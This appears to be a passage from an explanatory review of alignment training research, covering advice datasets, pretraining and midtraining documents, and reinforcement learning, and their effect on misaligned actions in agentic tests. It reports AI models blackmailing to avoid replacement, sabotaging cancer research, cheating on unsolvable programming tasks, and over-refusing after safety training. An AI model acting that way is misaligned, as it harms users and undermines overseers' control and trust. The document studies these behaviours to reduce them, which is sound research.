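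In the most efficient set, a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. In one conversation, the security architect of a power grid asked how far automated defences should act without human approval. The set contained no temptations for the AI itself.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (approximate) | Misaligned actions |
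|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios with correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with correct actions and reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice set also did better than the test-like sets on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. This matters more than the last 1%, because a model can learn to recognise one kind of trap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. (The two models also differ in other ways.)

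Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a response matter more than the action. Their results give stronger support to the weaker claim that better responses generalise better. To make the advice set, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. But a rewrite can improve an answer's judgement, tone and thoroughness as well as its reasons. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would need to compare two sets of answers that recommend the same actions equally well, one with explanations and one without.

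General quality is not the whole explanation either. When the researchers selected test-like responses with a model that scores how much people would like them, the result was even worse than 15%. They suspect its scores were a poor guide to what to do in such situations.

Three million tokens, about the length of 20 novels, is also far more than a handful of examples. The experiments do not test whether five demonstrations in a prompt would generalise better if they included reasons.

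### Does the model revert to its prior?

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training covers a kind of situation poorly, the model reverts to its prior from pretraining. Almost all the safety examples for Claude 4 were ordinary conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model works alone, reads a company's emails and can send its own. Claude may therefore treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it the way such stories usually go, with an AI that turns against people.

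In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, so less of it carried over when the model played other characters. The result does not show where the model's expectations of those characters came from.

A second experiment changed the prior directly. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that acts in line with the constitution. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests. They then fine-tuned the model on general chat examples. It took misaligned actions significantly less often than a model given the same fine-tuning without the stories. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The fine-tuning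 examples were the same throughout, so the gain must have come from the documents. Still, good stories might improve a model's behaviour whatever caused the original problem.

The main alternative explanation is that later training accidentally rewarded bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues argue against this because misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that score highly. But they ran only the parts of that training meant to teach harmlessness, so other parts could still have contributed.

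Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the role of pretraining text more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Two of the models received extra documents, about 1% of their training text, in which AIs faced a dilemma and behaved either well or badly. In each test question, the model read about a situation and chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Only some of the situations matched ones in the extra documents.

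| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose better, so ordinary web text seems to contribute to the problem. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Part of the difference remained after fine-tuning on chat and safety examples. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with extra good documents chose badly 9% of the time, versus 34% for the model with the usual text. However, the model with extra *bad* documents also did better than the one with the usual text, which a simple theory of reverting to the prior would not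 predict.

Choosing between two written options is a much easier test than resisting temptation while doing a job. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The good and bad documents had the expected effects on Tice and colleagues' questions. In more realistic conversations, the two sets mostly gave similar results, both at least as good as with no extra documents. When the model worked as an agent, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

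These results conflict less than they seem to, because the later training differed. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training and followed the documents with training on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. A better prior may therefore need later training that draws on it.

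### Identical examples, different values

If the demonstrations fit two rules equally well, a model's prior should decide between them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture.

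The first copy went on to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. Either value would lead to the same cheese preferences, so the difference must have come from the documents.

But the documents could also have changed the models' opinions by themselves, without affecting what they learned from the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment with six models and measured the part of the effect that needs both stages. Let T be how strongly a model expresses a value. The first sign in brackets shows whether it had the documents, and the second whether it had the cheese examples:

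$$T(+,+) - T(-,+) - T(+,-) + T(-,-).$$

This measure is zero if the documents raise T by the same amount with and without the cheese examples. Across the six models and two values, it ranged from −0.04 to +0.20. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. The cheese experiment illustrates how a prior can settle an ambiguous lesson, but the effect is not reliable.

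### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then applied the method to situations like those in Anthropic's blackmail test, where an AI working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could do something harmful to prevent it. They wrote a specification (a description of how the model should behave) that explains why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. They trained the model on 41 million tokens of documents about this specification, then on single exchanges in which an assistant followed it.

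| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction tuning only | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misaligned actions. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. Documents followed by demonstrations *without* written reasoning also did better than demonstrations with reasoning but no documents, so a model can apparently get the reasons from one stage and the behaviour from another.

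With the documents, the models also needed far fewer demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer for a comparable result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations did not include reasoning and ten times fewer when they did. But with plentiful demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and both versions approached zero misalignment. With both so close to zero, the test can't show whether the documents had stopped helping, and a harder test might still reveal a difference.

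In the same set-up, Li and colleagues expanded five rules into two versions of about the same length. One version explained the values behind each rule, and the other split each rule into many more specific ones. Both reduced misaligned actions compared with the five rules alone.

The explanations had a clearer advantage on one error, in which the model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, this error appeared in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. This comparison is better evidence for the value of reasons than the rewritten answers in Kutasov and colleagues' study, because the specifications were equally long and shared the same core rules, and each model had the same amount of training. But it also shows that detailed rules are a reasonable alternative, much as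 covering more parts of a task helps a model with new combinations.

### When examples conflict with the documents or omit a rule

Most of this evidence comes from developers testing their own methods, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on details of Anthropic's training. In an outside check, Baines and colleagues reproduced the main results for email agents, with rates close to the published ones. They then replaced 2% of Qwen2.5-32B's demonstrations with examples of the opposite behaviour. Misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model with the documents and reached 65% in the model without them, so the documents helped but did not prevent a large change.

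The same researchers studied this more closely with an artificial task in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One policy is to choose the cheapest crew. The other is to follow a charter that shares work fairly, for example by favouring the crew with the fewest voyages that year. Both policies gave the same answer in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples. After training on documents about the charter, the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the policies disagreed. When the documents were about profit instead, it chose the cheapest crew in 92% of such cases.

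Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced the first figure from 90% to 13%. Baines and colleagues found it surprising that so few examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. But the other 98% of the examples contained no information about which policy was right, so every example that could distinguish between them contradicted the documents. If each of the 164 was only 10% more probable under the profit policy, together they would shift the odds by a factor of

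$$1.1^{164} \approx 6{,}000{,}000.$$

Fine-tuning is not a Bayesian calculation, but even an ideal Bayesian learner would probably have changed its policy. A prior can determine behaviour that the examples leave open, but it does little against examples that clearly contradict it. This is still a serious weakness in practice, because training data may contain a few bad examples that nobody has noticed.

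Conversation would not have revealed the change, because the model's knowledge of the charter was unchanged and it still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal report on Gemini 3 Flash, early midtrained models could list the values in the documents but did not reliably act on them.

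Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the demonstrations never showed. They fine-tuned models on examples that clearly favoured the charter, but in which two of its seven clauses never affected the answer. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses in 53% of cases with the documents and 19% without. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with descriptions, so much of the benefit had apparently come from demonstrations inside the documents.

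In another experiment, demonstrations made models *less* likely to follow rules that the demonstrations left out. The researchers invented a dialect of Python, described all its rules in documents, and fine-tuned models on programs that used only half of them. In the version of GLM-4.5-Air given the most documents, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while use of the others fell from 75% to 50%. Seeing a thousand programs without a feature may have taught the model to leave it out. The missing rules were also arbitrary conventions, such as writing "AND" in capitals, so the model could not have inferred them from the demonstrated ones. An ethical principle may connect different situations in a way that such conventions do not.

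### Rewarding good behaviour in one subject

Reinforcement learning can also make good behaviour spread, as documents and written reasons can. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used it at OpenAI to reward 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They had a language model write conversations in 12 fields that tested these traits under pressure. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good answer retracts the claim without inventing a new source.

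These conversations made up only 5% of the training data, and the rest was standard material. A comparison model had the same amount of training on standard material alone. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that neither model had first trained on documents about the desired behaviour. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that differed from the conversations in format, source or subject. Its average score across all 53 tests was nine percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and there were three significant declines.

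A stricter version of the experiment trained a model only on conversations about health. On tests unrelated to health, this model beat the comparison model 17 times out of 19. For example, on programming problems with no honest solution, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the comparison model. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment. Although the subjects differed, training and testing often involved the same traits, since inventing a medical source and faking a test result are both dishonest.

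To separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of what the training rewarded, Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained on the same multi-subject conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven, so exposure to difficult situations was not enough. This control is cleaner than the comparisons in Kutasov and colleagues' study, but it does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the criteria rewarded honesty, caution and good judgement together.

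The model may also have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. To reduce this possibility, 16 of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of them, but by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

The researchers also tested how well the good behaviour withstood later training by fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score of a model from before reinforcement learning fell by 0.36. However, the second model had also not had the standard reinforcement learning, so the resistance may not have come from rewarding good traits in particular.

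### Unintended lessons

Training for good behaviour can also spread unwanted habits. On the alignment tests, OpenAI's model refused 23.9% of requests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. Some of these refusals were probably appropriate, but the rate also rose in everyday conversations, from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusing more often does not explain the main result, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

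Google DeepMind researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote conversations in which it did. The fine-tuned model then asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" Each conversation was reasonable on its own, but if nearly every example calls for a question, always asking one fits the examples as well as asking only when necessary.

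Style spread in the same way. Many of the team's training responses opened by validating the user's feelings. When the researchers removed those responses, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. They had also expected the model to become less willing to confirm a user's delusions, but its score on that test stayed about the same, so test scores alone would not have revealed the change in style.

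The team now searches each new set of examples for patterns that recur too often, and mixes the set with ordinary training conversations. These conversations also protect skills that the new examples don't exercise. None of the team's examples of good conduct used tools, and some models trained on them became worse at using tools. On a test of ethical conduct, a model's failure to use a tool could look like a principled refusal to act.
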